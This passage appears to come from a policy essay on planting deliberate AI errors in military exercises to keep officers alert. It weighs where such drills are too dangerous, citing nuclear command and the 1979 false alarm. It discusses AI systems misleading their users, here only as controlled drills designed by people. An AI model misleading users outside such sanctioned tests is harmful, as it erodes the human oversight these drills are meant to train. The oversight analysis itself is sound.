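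Most of these controls work on the network or in exercise control, so the players would hardly notice them. The analysis presents the proposal's opponents as fearing that so many controls would make exercises slow and artificial. That complaint would be fair if officers had to deal with the controls themselves.

### Where live drills are ruled out

Planted errors are too dangerous in some real operations, even with safeguards. Hunter and colleagues give the example of nuclear command and control, where they consider it extremely dangerous for an AI system ever to mislead its user. They advise being less confident that a drill can be stopped wherever people decide under time pressure, decisions are open-ended or irreversible, or few fail-safes exist. By that standard, planted errors are also too dangerous in missile warning, live targeting and medical evacuation. The same is probably true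 of a brigade's morning summary during a war, because other units may act on it before anyone can correct it.

For less dangerous work, Hunter and colleagues suggest that a manager could secretly schedule a drill for a time when there is no emergency. That may be safe enough for a hospital's routine emails. A headquarters on operations has less control over events, so an emergency can begin during a drill that was scheduled for a quiet hour.

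One proposed safeguard for nuclear command is to drill people only in a dedicated training environment. That environment must be truly separate, because the false attack that caused the 1979 alarm also came from a system meant only for testing. Other countries may also be watching. Five days after the alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote privately to Carter that it had been "fraught with a tremendous danger", as the National Security Archive recounts. Designers should therefore rule out any fabrication that could make real aircraft take off or real units change their alert status, even if exercise control could tell everyone on its own side the truth within minutes.
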